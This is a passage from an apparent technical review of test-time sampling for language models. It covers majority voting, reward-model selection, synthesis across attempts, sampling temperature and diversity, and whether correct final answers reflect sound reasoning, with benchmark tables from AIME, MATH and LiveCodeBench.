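The vote's accuracy reached 0.45 by about 64 draws and hardly changed afterwards, because by then the vote usually returned the model's most common answer. On 43% of the problems, the correct answer appeared among the draws but lost the vote. Using the measure 1/Σpₐ² from the previous section, Bay and Yearick found a median of about thirteen effective different answers per problem, so the 256 draws on a typical problem mostly repeated a small set of answers.

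Voting misses fewer of the correct answers in the pool when the model is stronger and the benchmark is easier. In Bay and Yearick's analysis of the GSM8K draws that Brown and colleagues had released, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right on 77% of single draws and 87% of votes, and it had at least one correct answer among its samples for every problem. The 70B model was right on 93% of single draws and 97% of votes.

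### Voting with reasoning models

These experiments used models from 2022 to 2024. Newer reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, make fewer errors on such benchmarks, so testing them requires harder problems. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) collected at least 80 answers per problem from each of 11 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. Its tests included the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 999.

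They compared several selection rules on this exam, using pools of five sampled answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The margins in the table are two standard errors on each side.

| Rule, applied to five draws | Accuracy on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|
| Perfect verifier (pass@5) | 91.0% ± 1.3 |
| Plurality vote | 85.4% ± 2.0 |
| A language model compares answers in a knockout tournament | 82.9% ± 2.6 |
| A language model chooses from the whole set | 81.3% ± 2.4 |
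| Highest score from a reward model (three tested) | 79.8% to 80.0% ± 2.5 |
| Draw picked at random | 76.3% ± 2.7 |
| Draw in which the model's own probabilities are most confident | 75.8% ± 2.5 |

The vote closed about 60% of the gap between a random draw and a perfect verifier, without using a second model. Its lead over the tournament is within the margins of error, but its lead over the reward models is too large to dismiss. The last row is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding on PaLM that a model's confidence in the tokens it writes is a poor guide to whether the solution is right.

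Komiyama and colleagues estimate that with unlimited draws the vote for this model would settle at 90.0%, or 27 of the 30 problems. That is close to its pass@5, whereas the 1B Llama model's vote levelled off at about half its pass@256. The gap is small when a model's most common answer is right on nearly all problems. But one exam of 30 problems is a small sample, in which each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

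They also reduced the number of samples that voting needs. After every draw, their procedure recalculates the odds that the leading answer is the model's most common one, allowing for answers that have not appeared yet. It stops when the evidence passes a threshold, so it may need only three identical answers on an easy problem but continues sampling when the answers are divided. On MATH-500, an average of three draws per problem gave the same accuracy as a fixed ten draws, and an average of about ten matched a fixed 100. The saving in tokens was smaller because the problems on which the procedure stops early tend to have short solutions. The procedure also stops almost at once if a model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time, since it tests only whether an answer is the most common, not whether it is correct.

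Mixing models can raise the limit on accuracy from voting, since another model may have a different most common answer. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 would reach only 73.0% on AIME 2025 with unlimited votes, but a weighted mixture of it with GPT-OSS-20B reached 93.3%, one more problem than GPT-OSS-20B solved alone. In a fairer test, the weights were learned on the 2024 exam and applied to the 2025 one. The mixture matched or beat its best member in 106 of 165 combinations of three models.

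### When the vote discards a correct answer

Voting sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, measured how often this happens with two very small models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They ran each model at normal 16-bit precision and compressed to 4 bits per parameter, as developers do to fit a model on a phone or laptop. For each of 200 problems per benchmark, they compared the greedy answer with a vote over five draws at temperature 0.7.

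The difference between the two accuracies has two parts. The vote helps when it corrects a wrong greedy answer and harms when it replaces a right one, so

accuracy of the vote = greedy accuracy + share helped − share harmed

Three of the eight combinations of model, precision and benchmark show the range of results:

| Model and benchmark | Greedy | Vote of five | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
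| Gemma, 16-bit, GSM8K | 37.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen, 16-bit, GSM8K | 39.0% | 40.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen, 4-bit, MATH-500 | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |

Voting improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations and reduced it in one. Even where accuracy improved, voting replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of all problems. This happened mostly because the draws disagreed with each other. Five draws from the 16-bit Qwen model contained 3.8 different answers on average, and with that much disagreement a wrong answer can win with two votes. In 80% to 90% of the harmful cases, the winning answer had at most two votes. In roughly half of the harmful cases, the correct answer was among the five draws but lost the vote.

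The one net loss, with 14 problems harmed and eight helped, is weak evidence that voting makes a model worse. If harm and help were equally likely, 22 changed answers would split at least that unevenly about 29% of the time. Yang and colleagues generated each set of answers only once, and their confidence intervals do not include the variation between sets. The vote also used answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7, while the baseline used no sampling, and sampling may itself lower a compressed model's accuracy. The evidence that voting discards right answers is much stronger, because this happened in all eight combinations.

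Yang and colleagues suggest voting only where it is likely to help. Their program measures the gap between the two most probable tokens at each step of the greedy answer. It takes a vote only if the average gap is small or if other simple features of the problem indicate that voting is likely to help. This cut computation by 36% to 79% and kept about 98% of the accuracy of voting every time. The 98% figure is uncertain, with lower confidence limits between 76% and 86%.

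### Why a reward model can get worse with more draws

The result of a majority vote stabilizes as more answers are sampled, but choosing the answer that a reward model scores highest gets riskier with each draw. Thousands of answers may include a strange one that the reward model badly overrates, and this rule will select it. Di, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove in *Best-of-Majority* how bad this can get in the worst case.

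Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that the reward model's typical error is 0.05, so its average squared error over the language model's draws is 0.0025. A wrong answer that appears once in N draws contributes only 1/N of its squared error to this average, so its error can be as large as 0.05 × √N without pushing the average above 0.0025. That limit is 0.5 for an answer that appears once in 100 draws and 1 for an answer that appears once in 400, so a worthless answer of the second kind could receive full marks. A pool of 400 draws has a 63% chance of containing such an answer.

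Their remedy combines the two rules. It first discards every answer that occurs too rarely, then picks the highest-scoring answer among the rest. An answer that makes up at least a tenth of the draws can have an error of at most 0.05 × √10, or about 0.16, however large the pool. Di and colleagues prove that no rule can do better in the worst case by more than constant and logarithmic factors, and report that theirs beat both the vote and the plain reward model on mathematics problems. Its weakness is that it discards the correct answer whenever that answer is rarer than the cut-off, and users do not know how rare it is. In practice, performance with the reward model that Brown and colleagues tested levelled off at around 100 draws, a milder failure than the theorem allows.

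### Synthesis instead of selection

All the rules so far return an answer that appears in at least one draw. Bateni, Lattanzi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Algorithmic Thinking Theory* that this is too limiting on the hardest problems, because the useful ideas are spread over several flawed attempts and a model has to combine them.

Bateni and colleagues' main example is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants write full proofs. They cite Huang and Yang, who gave leading models 32 attempts per problem and selected the best. The selected attempts scored between 31.6% and 38.1%. A pipeline in which a model wrote a proof, checked it and revised it over many rounds scored 85.7%. Bateni and colleagues describe this as five of the six problems, although that would be 83.3%.

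The gap is large, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of synthesis. The pipeline also checked its own proofs repeatedly, and checking alone might account for much of the gain. A low score for the best of 32 may also reflect poor selection, since a vote can't match proofs and something has to judge them. Interpreting the comparison would require knowing the share of problems for which at least one of the 32 proofs was correct.

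The mathematical part of the argument is more modest than the claim about combining flawed attempts. In its simplest version, a model solves a problem with probability p when it starts from nothing. If it first reads a small group of earlier attempts of which at least one is correct, the probability rises to q. Suppose that p is 0.1, q is 0.6 and each group has five attempts. A group of five fresh attempts contains a correct one 41% of the time, so an answer written after reading them is correct with probability 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.41, or about 0.30. Repeating the step with groups of these improved answers gives the following:

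| Rounds of synthesis | Model calls for one final answer | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 6 | 30% |
| 2 | 31 | 52% |
| 3 | 156 | 59% |

Further rounds raise the chance to at most about 59%, just below q. If one wrong answer had a probability of 0.3, a plurality vote over 156 draws would almost certainly fail here. But a verifier would find a correct answer among 156 fresh draws almost every time.

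The theoretical model's results depend on q being larger than p, so a language model reading five attempts must be able to identify, at least some of the time, which one to trust. Synthesis therefore relies on the language model's own judgement instead of an outside verifier, and works only as well as that judgement. The theoretical model also treats each attempt as simply right or wrong, so it cannot represent a correct proof assembled from several incorrect ones. Bateni and colleagues leave partly correct solutions to future work. Their theorems show how synthesis can recover a correct answer that a vote would lose, but the stronger claim that it can build a correct answer from incorrect attempts still rests on examples like the Olympiad.

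### What each rule needs

The rules differ in what a user must supply as well as in where they stop improving.

| Rule | What the user must have | Where it stops improving |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a draw that passes a check | A reliable verifier | Still rising at 10,000 draws on hard benchmarks |
| Plurality vote | Short answers that can match | After tens of draws to about 100, at the share of problems whose most common answer is right |
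| Vote weighted by the model's own probabilities | Token probabilities, corrected for length | About the same accuracy as the plain vote for PaLM-540B |
| Highest reward-model score | A reward model that ranks rare answers well | At around 100 draws in Brown and colleagues' tests, and it can decline |
| Synthesis | A model that can recognize and use a good attempt | Just below the accuracy the model has when it reads a correct attempt |

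For a question with a short answer and no verifier, the plurality vote is the natural first choice. It needs no other model, and in the results above for PaLM-540B and GPT-OSS-20B, no other rule that works without a verifier beat it by more than 0.2 percentage points. Most of its benefit comes from the first few dozen draws. When a verifier is available, using it to select from a large pool of answers works far better than any of the other rules.

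### Open problems with a proof checker

The most capable models now attempt problems that cost hundreds of dollars per sample, so researchers usually collect very few samples, but even two runs can be informative. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro twice on 48 very hard mathematics problems, as reported in its *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Each run solved six problems and together they solved eight, so the model solved four problems both times and four only once. The two runs used different software, so they are not quite repeated samples from the same setup.

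A more recent benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), uses 68 conjectures that nobody had resolved, chosen for interest and difficulty from several hundred questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A program checks the proofs, so it can pick out a correct one from many attempts.

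Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the first results. Five models each attempted all 68 problems once, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varying agent software. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems.

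| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The rise from two solved problems to five required larger budgets. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every try, always for less than $300. Every success on the other three cost more than $300, so the original limit would have ended those attempts before they succeeded. Repetition probably mattered too, since Astra solved two of those three problems only once in three tries, but the two effects cannot be separated in these attempts. Epoch AI warns that the attempts do not count as a benchmark score.

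The failures are even harder to interpret. Astra made 172 attempts on the other 63 problems, mostly two to five on each, and solved none of them. But if it could solve a problem one time in five, it would still fail three attempts in a row about half the time. Measuring such success rates accurately would be very expensive, since all the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run.

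According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Within two months, other people or systems had therefore solved at least some of the problems that Astra had failed to solve in a handful of attempts.

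## Experiments on temperature and diversity

The experiments in the previous section mostly kept the temperature fixed, usually between 0.5 and 0.8. A higher temperature makes the draws more varied, but beyond some point it also makes each draw less likely to be correct. Whether the added variety is worth the lower accuracy depends on the number of draws and the rule that combines them.

In a hypothetical test with two questions, a model at a temperature near zero always answers the first correctly and the second incorrectly. At a higher temperature, its success rates are 0.8 on the first question and 0.1 on the second.

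| Measure | Near zero | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| One draw correct | 50% | 45% |
| At least one of ten correct (pass@10) | 50% | 83% |
| All ten correct (pass^10) | 50% | 5% |

The higher temperature is much better for someone who has a verifier, but much worse for someone who needs the same correct answer every time. A plurality vote over many draws would still get the easy question right, and it would also get the hard one right if each wrong answer had a probability below 0.1.

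### The best temperature for k draws

Chen and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best temperature for generating code rises with k, the number of samples per problem. *CarBoN* (2025) found a similar pattern when a system keeps the highest-scoring of N answers. Lower temperatures worked better when N was small, but higher ones were necessary as N grew because many answers drawn at a low temperature are nearly identical.

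*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured the effect question by question. It tested four open-weight models on programming problems (LiveCodeBench), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and multiple-choice questions about what characters believe about each other's beliefs (Hi-ToM). For each question, the researchers typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. The table gives pass@k for Mistral 7B Instruct on the 359 LiveCodeBench problems that it solved at least once in a thousand draws at its best temperature.

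| k | T = 0.1 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.8 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | 18.6% | 16.4% | 14.3% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 26.6% | 38.0% | 47.5% | 46.6% | 27.3% | 0.6% |
| 512 | 37.3% | 66.0% | 87.9% | 89.1% | 65.9% | 4.4% |

Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowers the success rate by 4.3 percentage points with one sample but raises it by 23.1 points with 512. At 2.0, hardly any programs work, and 512 attempts do not make up for it.

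The best temperature does not always rise with k, the number of draws. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.2 for one draw to 1.2 for 1,024 draws with GPT-OSS-20B, and from 0.2 to 1.0 with Qwen3-0.6B. On LiveCodeBench, it was 0.9 at both the smallest and largest k for GPT-OSS-20B and stayed at 0.7 for Qwen3-0.6B.

As the temperature rises, the success rate on an individual question typically starts at 1 and falls if the greedy answer is correct, or starts at 0, climbs to a peak and then falls if the greedy answer is wrong. Orly and colleagues report that very few questions depart from these patterns. However, their fitting procedure allows only one peak per curve, so the smooth curves are not evidence that a second peak never occurs.

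With k draws per question, only some of the questions affect the choice of temperature. At 100 draws, doubling the success rate from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the chance of at least one correct answer from 63% to 87%. Doubling it from 0.0001 to 0.0002 raises that chance only from 1% to 2%, and doubling it from 0.3 to 0.6 makes practically no difference because the model solves the question anyway. The questions that matter most have success rates near 1/k, so the choice depends on harder questions as k grows. Success rates on harder questions also tend to peak at higher temperatures. On MATH-500, excluding questions that peak close to zero, the average peak temperature rose with difficulty for three of the four models (from 0.49 to 0.70 for Mistral) and fell for Qwen3-8B.

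A developer can therefore choose a temperature for a given k without knowing exactly how hard future questions will be. Orly and colleagues tested this by drastically changing the mix of easy and hard questions used to choose the temperature. Even with the most distorted mixes, about 90% of the chosen temperatures lost less than a tenth of the achievable pass@k.

### Mixing temperatures

If each question has its own best temperature, spreading the draws over several temperatures might solve more questions than any single setting. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) gave the strongest evidence for this in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*. They drew 1,024 answers per question at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy answer. Across four Qwen3 models and five benchmarks, the combined pool solved an average of 7.3 percentage points more questions than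 1,024 draws at temperature 0.6.

The combined pool was twelve times as large, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of mixing temperatures from the effect of drawing more samples. Wu and colleagues also ran a fairer test with Qwen3-4B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, drawing 13,312 samples per problem at a temperature of 0.7. The extra samples reached the correct final answer on more problems, but GPT-5 checked the reasoning and classified those successes as guesses. The mixture of temperatures solved two more problems (6.67 percentage points).

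A difference of two problems is weak evidence when each depends on a few correct draws. In the case Wu and colleagues describe in detail, the model solved a problem twice in 1,024 draws at temperature 0.7 and never at 0.9. If its success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a set of 1,024 draws would still contain no correct answer about 14% of the time.

Orly and colleagues calculated the best division of draws among temperatures and compared it with the best single temperature for each k. When they tuned and scored both on the same LiveCodeBench questions, with up to 512 draws, the mixture gained at most 0.1 percentage points for Mistral and nothing measurable for GPT-OSS-20B. The mixture beat a single temperature fixed across all k by about 10% at some values of k. Dividing draws evenly among all temperatures did somewhat worse than using a well-chosen single temperature, but it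 is reasonable when tuning isn't possible.

Splitting draws among several temperatures gains little because each draw at one question's best temperature leaves one fewer for another's. Suppose two questions each have a success rate of 0.02 at their own best temperature and practically zero at the other's. Splitting 100 draws evenly gives each question a 64% chance of being solved. If some temperature in between gives both questions a success rate of 0.015, putting all 100 draws there gives each a 78% chance. If the rate in between is only 0.005, the chance drops to 39% and splitting is better. In this simple case, splitting is better only when the temperature in between reduces the success rate by more than half. For most questions of similar difficulty, the useful temperatures overlap enough for a compromise to work.

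The two studies do not contradict each other outright. Orly and colleagues excluded questions with a best success rate below 1 in 1,000, and some of the gains that Wu and colleagues report probably come from questions near or below that limit. Mixing temperatures may still help find very rare successes, but showing this would take far more draws per temperature.

### Keeping hot draws coherent

A high temperature harms long answers most, because every token is another chance to go wrong. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being unusable, only 37% of 1,000-token answers will contain no unusable tokens. Verine and colleagues analysed how temperature affects recall, the share of the full range of good texts that a model's output covers. In the simplified case they solved, recall first rises with temperature and then falls, ending below its value at a temperature of 1. It falls because only a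 tiny part of the vocabulary fits at most points in a text, so flattening the probabilities mostly makes unsuitable tokens more likely.

Truncation rules such as top-k and top-p limit this damage by removing unlikely tokens. Min-p, another common rule, keeps tokens with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) introduces a newer rule that keeps tokens whose probability is at least the sum of the squares of all the token probabilities, so the user has no threshold to set. This sum is the chance that two independent picks would give the same token.

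The rules can differ a lot. In an invented example, three sensible tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at a high temperature, and the remaining 0.4 is spread evenly over 4,000 nonsensical ones.

| Rule | Tokens kept | Chance of a nonsensical token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,003 | 40% |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 3,003 | 33% |
| Top-k, 50 | 50 | 0.8% |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 3 | 0% |
| p-less | 2 | 0% |

Top-p does badly here because it must keep adding tokens until their combined probability reaches 0.9. P-less removes all the nonsense tokens but also a sensible one, which would reduce diversity if that token led to the only correct solution.

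Tan and colleagues compared such rules at temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0 on three older models, including Llama-3-70B. They report that p-less kept its accuracy on mathematics and reasoning tasks more consistently than the others. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, found no clear winner among several rules, including top-k, top-p and min-p, but did not test p-less. Quality fell with all of the rules they tested as the temperature rose.

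Troshin and colleagues traced much of this loss to a few sensitive tokens. They took 100 word problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved with greedy decoding and measured what happened when sampling replaced a single number in the solution. In one example, the model wrote 20 as the price of a pair of cleats under greedy decoding and reached the correct total of 115, while an alternative that began with 30 led to 105. Both numbers were probable enough to survive truncation. A rule based only on probabilities cannot distinguish this case from one where both continuations are good.

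Their remedy is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and estimates the risk of sampling at each token. The program picks the most likely token where the risk is high and samples elsewhere. This gave more diversity than min-p alone at the same accuracy, and the advantage was clearest at temperatures above 0.5. Training the classifier requires problems with checkable answers.

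### Wording, route and answer

Troshin and colleagues measured diversity by counting distinct word sequences in the correct answers, so two draws that solve a problem the same way but phrase it differently count as diverse. Different phrasing alone doesn't improve pass@k or the result of a vote. Pass@k improves only if some draw reaches the correct answer, and a vote improves only if the correct answer gains votes relative to the most common wrong one.

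Separate draws on one question are independent at any fixed temperature, so a higher temperature can help a vote only by changing the probabilities of the answers. Bay and Yearick cite a competition report by Nitarach, which tracked the effective sample size of votes across mixed models, as finding that high-temperature sampling largely decorrelates errors. But their own draws were already independent, and votes over those draws still failed on more than half of the problems.

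If the answer is a single token that the model writes immediately, temperature cannot change which answer wins a large vote, because it leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged. If the model reasons first, temperature can change the winner, because several routes can lead to the same answer. Suppose the model's first token determines the route. At a temperature of 1, one route with probability 0.4 leads to a wrong answer, three routes with probability 0.12 each lead to the correct answer, and twelve routes with probability 0.02 each lead to twelve other wrong answers.

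| Temperature | Misleading answer | Correct answer | Twelve other answers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| 2 | 19% | 31% | 50% |

At a temperature of 2, a vote over many draws returns the correct answer, even though most of the draws are wrong. But if the single strong route led to the correct answer and the three weaker ones led to the same wrong answer, the same increase in temperature would make the vote fail.

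Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a higher temperature raises the accuracy that voting approaches as the number of samples grows. Bay and Yearick registered a prediction that sampling settings that spread the answers more widely will raise this limit. They specified a test with at least 200 problems and 256 draws per setting, but left it to later work.

In a small experiment, *Stable LLM Ensemble* (Niimi, 2025) shows how combining answers can offset the damage to individual draws. Llama-3.1-8B predicted the star rating of each of 1,000 restaurant reviews five times, with a different example review in the prompt each time, and Niimi took the median of the five. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and here weight each star rating equally.

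| Examples in the prompts | Temperature | Average single run | Median of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.8 | 0.535 | 0.596 |
| Random | 1.5 | 0.446 | 0.591 |
| Chosen as representative | 0.8 | 0.537 | 0.557 |
| Chosen as representative | 1.5 | 0.485 | 0.636 |

The higher temperature, 1.5, made single runs worse on average with both kinds of examples. The median improved with representative examples but barely changed with random ones. Niimi concludes that random examples provide little extra diversity at the higher temperature, but this is doubtful because the scores of the five runs with random examples were much more spread out at 1.5. Niimi tested only one set of five examples of each kind, so the difference may also come from the particular reviews used. Each prediction was a single token, so errors could not accumulate as they can in longer answers.

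### Varying the plan on purpose

A more direct way to vary the model's approach is to ask it for different approaches. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) compared ordinary repeated sampling with two planning methods. In Verbalized Sampling, the model lists several approaches to a problem and estimates a probability for each. In GROOT, it draws up a tree of decisions and picks different paths through it. With both methods, a separate call then writes a full answer for each approach.

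Using each plan once can raise pass@k because success rates then vary across the draws on a question. If two draws both have a success rate of 0.5, they both fail 25% of the time. If one has a success rate of 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is the same, but both fail only 9% of the time. Pass@k improves as long as the variation does not lower the average too much. However, evaluators cannot treat these draws as repeated samples with a single success rate p, because the prompts differ.

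Gurung and colleagues tested the methods on planning about the next 200 words of a story. The table shows how many of the 6,295 passages had at least one plan, out of 16, that made the real continuation at least 5% more predictable to a model.

| Method | Standard temperature | Temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | 1,921 | 5,326 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 2,835 | 5,310 |
| GROOT | 2,775 | 5,366 |

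Here, raising the temperature helped much more than deliberate planning, and at 1.5, planning added almost nothing. But the 5% threshold is lenient, and many plausible plans may meet it.

Planning had a clearer advantage on programming problems. With equal numbers of draws, both planning methods produced more correct programs than ordinary sampling. Gurung and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on its own correct programs and tested it with ordinary prompts on problems that the original model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. The results are averages over two benchmarks not used in training.

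| Training data | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| 4 draws per problem, same prompt | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| 4 draws at temperature 1.5 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 8.0% |
| 64 draws at temperature 1.5 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| 4 draws with GROOT | 1.4% | 6.7% | 15.5% |
| 4 draws with Verbalized Sampling | 1.8% | 7.6% | 17.5% |

Drawing sixteen times as many samples at high temperature did not make up for the lack of varied plans. Even training only on incorrect programs from the planning methods raised pass@64 to 12.8% with GROOT and 14.8% with Verbalized Sampling, so the variety of approaches was useful in itself. These figures measure how useful the samples are for training, which may differ from how useful they are in a pool with a verifier. The sample counts also exclude the extra planning call for each problem.

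Some lost diversity may not be recoverable with any sampling setting. Gurung and colleagues cite 2026 work in which Karouzos and colleagues traced a loss of diversity to post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and found that changes to sampling alone could not reverse it. Verine and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from theory. They propose training models for broad coverage first, then lowering the temperature when a task requires precision.

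### What counts as high

What counts as a high temperature depends on the model, the task and any truncation. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-20B solved 38.9% of the included problems per draw at a temperature of 0.5, 40.2% at 1.0, 21.4% at 1.5 and 0.7% at 2.0. For that model and task, temperatures up to about 1.0 do not hurt accuracy, and 1.5 is high. Truncation raises the threshold because a temperature of 1.5 with top-p at 0.9, as in Niimi's experiment, allows fewer unlikely tokens than 1.5 without truncation.

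The answer format also matters. On Hi-ToM, the best temperature for Qwen3-8B was 2.5 for one draw and 3.0 for 1,024. The benchmark has 15 options per question, and Orly and colleagues kept only questions with a success rate below 0.30 at every temperature in a first round. A model guessing at random would be right once in 15 draws on average and would have about a 95% chance of at least one correct answer in 45 draws. Very hot sampling can therefore raise pass@k on such a test simply by bringing the model closer to random guessing.

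A result from repeated sampling is hard to interpret or reproduce unless the researchers report how they sampled. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports a temperature of 0.6, top-p of 0.95, and output limits of 60,000 tokens for one model and 92,000 for the others. It also explains how the researchers divided 64 attempts per question into sets of 16. The output limit matters because an attempt that reaches it may stop before giving an answer. Researchers should also say how the prompts or plans varied, if they did. If they tried several temperatures, they should say whether they chose the best one on the test questions, because that choice makes the result look slightly better than it would on new questions.

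## Whether a correct answer shows correct reasoning

Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of k draws ends in the right answer. Researchers often also infer from a single success that the model can produce a correct way of solving the problem. According to *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a high pass@k indicates that the correct reasoning lies within the model's sampling distribution, while consistent failure over a vast number of draws suggests that the problem is beyond the model's reasoning boundary. Whether the correct reasoning lies within that distribution matters for training, because reinforcement learning can strengthen a solution only if the model sometimes produces it.

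### The existence argument

The argument from one success has three steps:

1. One draw ended in the correct answer.
2. The model therefore gives some text that ends in this answer a probability above zero.
3. Text that ends in the correct answer contains correct reasoning, so correct reasoning has a probability above zero too.

Without truncation, a language model gives every possible text some probability, including every correct solution short enough to fit in the output, so it is trivially true that the model can produce a correct solution, even if no sample has succeeded. This holds even for an untrained network. If such a network had a vocabulary of 50,000 equally likely tokens, it would produce a particular 500-token solution with a probability of about 10⁻²³⁵⁰, and nobody would ever see it. A useful claim about what a model can do must therefore include how often the model does it.

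The rate of correct answers is still not the rate of correct reasoning, because flawed reasoning can end in the right answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, separate the two sources of success. Let s be the share of draws with sound reasoning, α the probability that sound reasoning ends in the correct answer, and β the probability that flawed reasoning does. The success rate is then

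p = sα + (1 − s)β

and the share of correct draws that contain sound reasoning is sα / p. If s is much smaller than β, nearly all the successes are lucky.

### Guessing on an exam with a thousand possible answers

Answers on the AIME run from 000 to 999, so a uniform random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The probability that at least one of k independent guesses is right is 1 − 0.999^k.

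| Guesses per question | At least one correct | Expected number solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 1.9 |
| 1,024 | 64% | 19.2 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 30.0 |

A random number generator with 1,024 tries per problem would solve about 19 of the exam's 30 problems, as measured by pass@k. The next table adds a model that sometimes reasons soundly. It assumes that sound reasoning always gives the right answer (α = 1) and that flawed reasoning amounts to a uniform guess (β = 0.001).

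| Share of draws with sound reasoning | Share of correct draws that are sound | At least one correct draw in 1,024 | At least one sound draw in 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 64% | 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 68% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 87% | 64% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

Pass@1024 is almost the same for a model that never reasons soundly and for one that does so once in 10,000 draws. The number of correct draws is more informative. If a model guesses uniformly 1,024 times on a question, it gets at least two correct answers 27% of the time, but at least six only about 0.07% of the time. Over 30 questions, the chance that any reaches six is about 2%. In the AIME 2025 case from the previous section, a model solved a problem twice in 1,024 draws at one temperature, so the count alone does not rule out guessing.

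Uniform guessing is only a reference point, because a model can guess better or worse than that. The wording of a problem often narrows the range of plausible answers. A question about the length of a walk in minutes, for example, has perhaps a few hundred. But a model that keeps applying the same wrong method keeps producing the same wrong answer. If only one draw in twenty were a uniform guess and the rest repeated a wrong answer, the chance of guessing correctly at least once in 1,024 draws would drop from 64% to 5%.

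### A baseline that ignores the question

In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) measured how well informed guessing works on real benchmarks. They guessed the same k answers for every MATH test question, using the k most common answers in the training set. They compared the results with the samples that Brown and colleagues had collected on 128 MATH problems.

| 1,000 answers per question | Questions with a correct answer |
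|---|---|
| 1,000 draws from Llama-3-70B | 97% |
| 10 draws from Llama-3-70B, then the 990 most common training answers | 91% |
| The 1,000 most common training answers | 73% |

The fixed list did better than every Pythia model. Pythia-160M reached 57% coverage with 10,000 samples per problem, while the list covered 73% of the same problems with 1,000 answers.

To correct for guessing, Yona and colleagues subtract the list's coverage from the model's and divide the result by the share of questions the list leaves unsolved. On this scale, Llama-3-70B scores 0.89 with 1,000 draws, and the mixture scores 0.67 with ten. They conclude that most of the benefit of repeated sampling on such benchmarks comes from the first few draws.

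The comparison shows that when k is large, final answers on MATH are not enough to distinguish reasoning from guessing. The mixture's result does not prove that Llama's other 990 draws were guesses, because the list has an advantage unrelated to reasoning. Its 1,000 answers are all different, whereas a model's draws include repeats.

Yona and colleagues also read ten Pythia-12B solutions that ended in the right answer and found wrong reasoning in nine. In one of the nine, two cyclists ride towards each other and the problem asks how far one of them had ridden when they met. The model reaches 10 = 4x and concludes that x = 5. The equation gives 2.5, but the correct answer happens to be 5. Ten solutions from one weak model are too few to show how common this is elsewhere, but they refute the general rule that a right answer implies right reasoning.

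On EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions, listing common answers beat sampling the model once k was large enough. Some of the question categories have few possible answers, and the training set contains many of those answers.

### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

The direct way to check the reasoning is to read the solutions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions step by step. The checkers marked a solution as a false positive if its final answer was right but it lacked an essential step or contained illogical reasoning, a miscalculation or a misunderstood concept. They ignored small slips that did not affect the answer.

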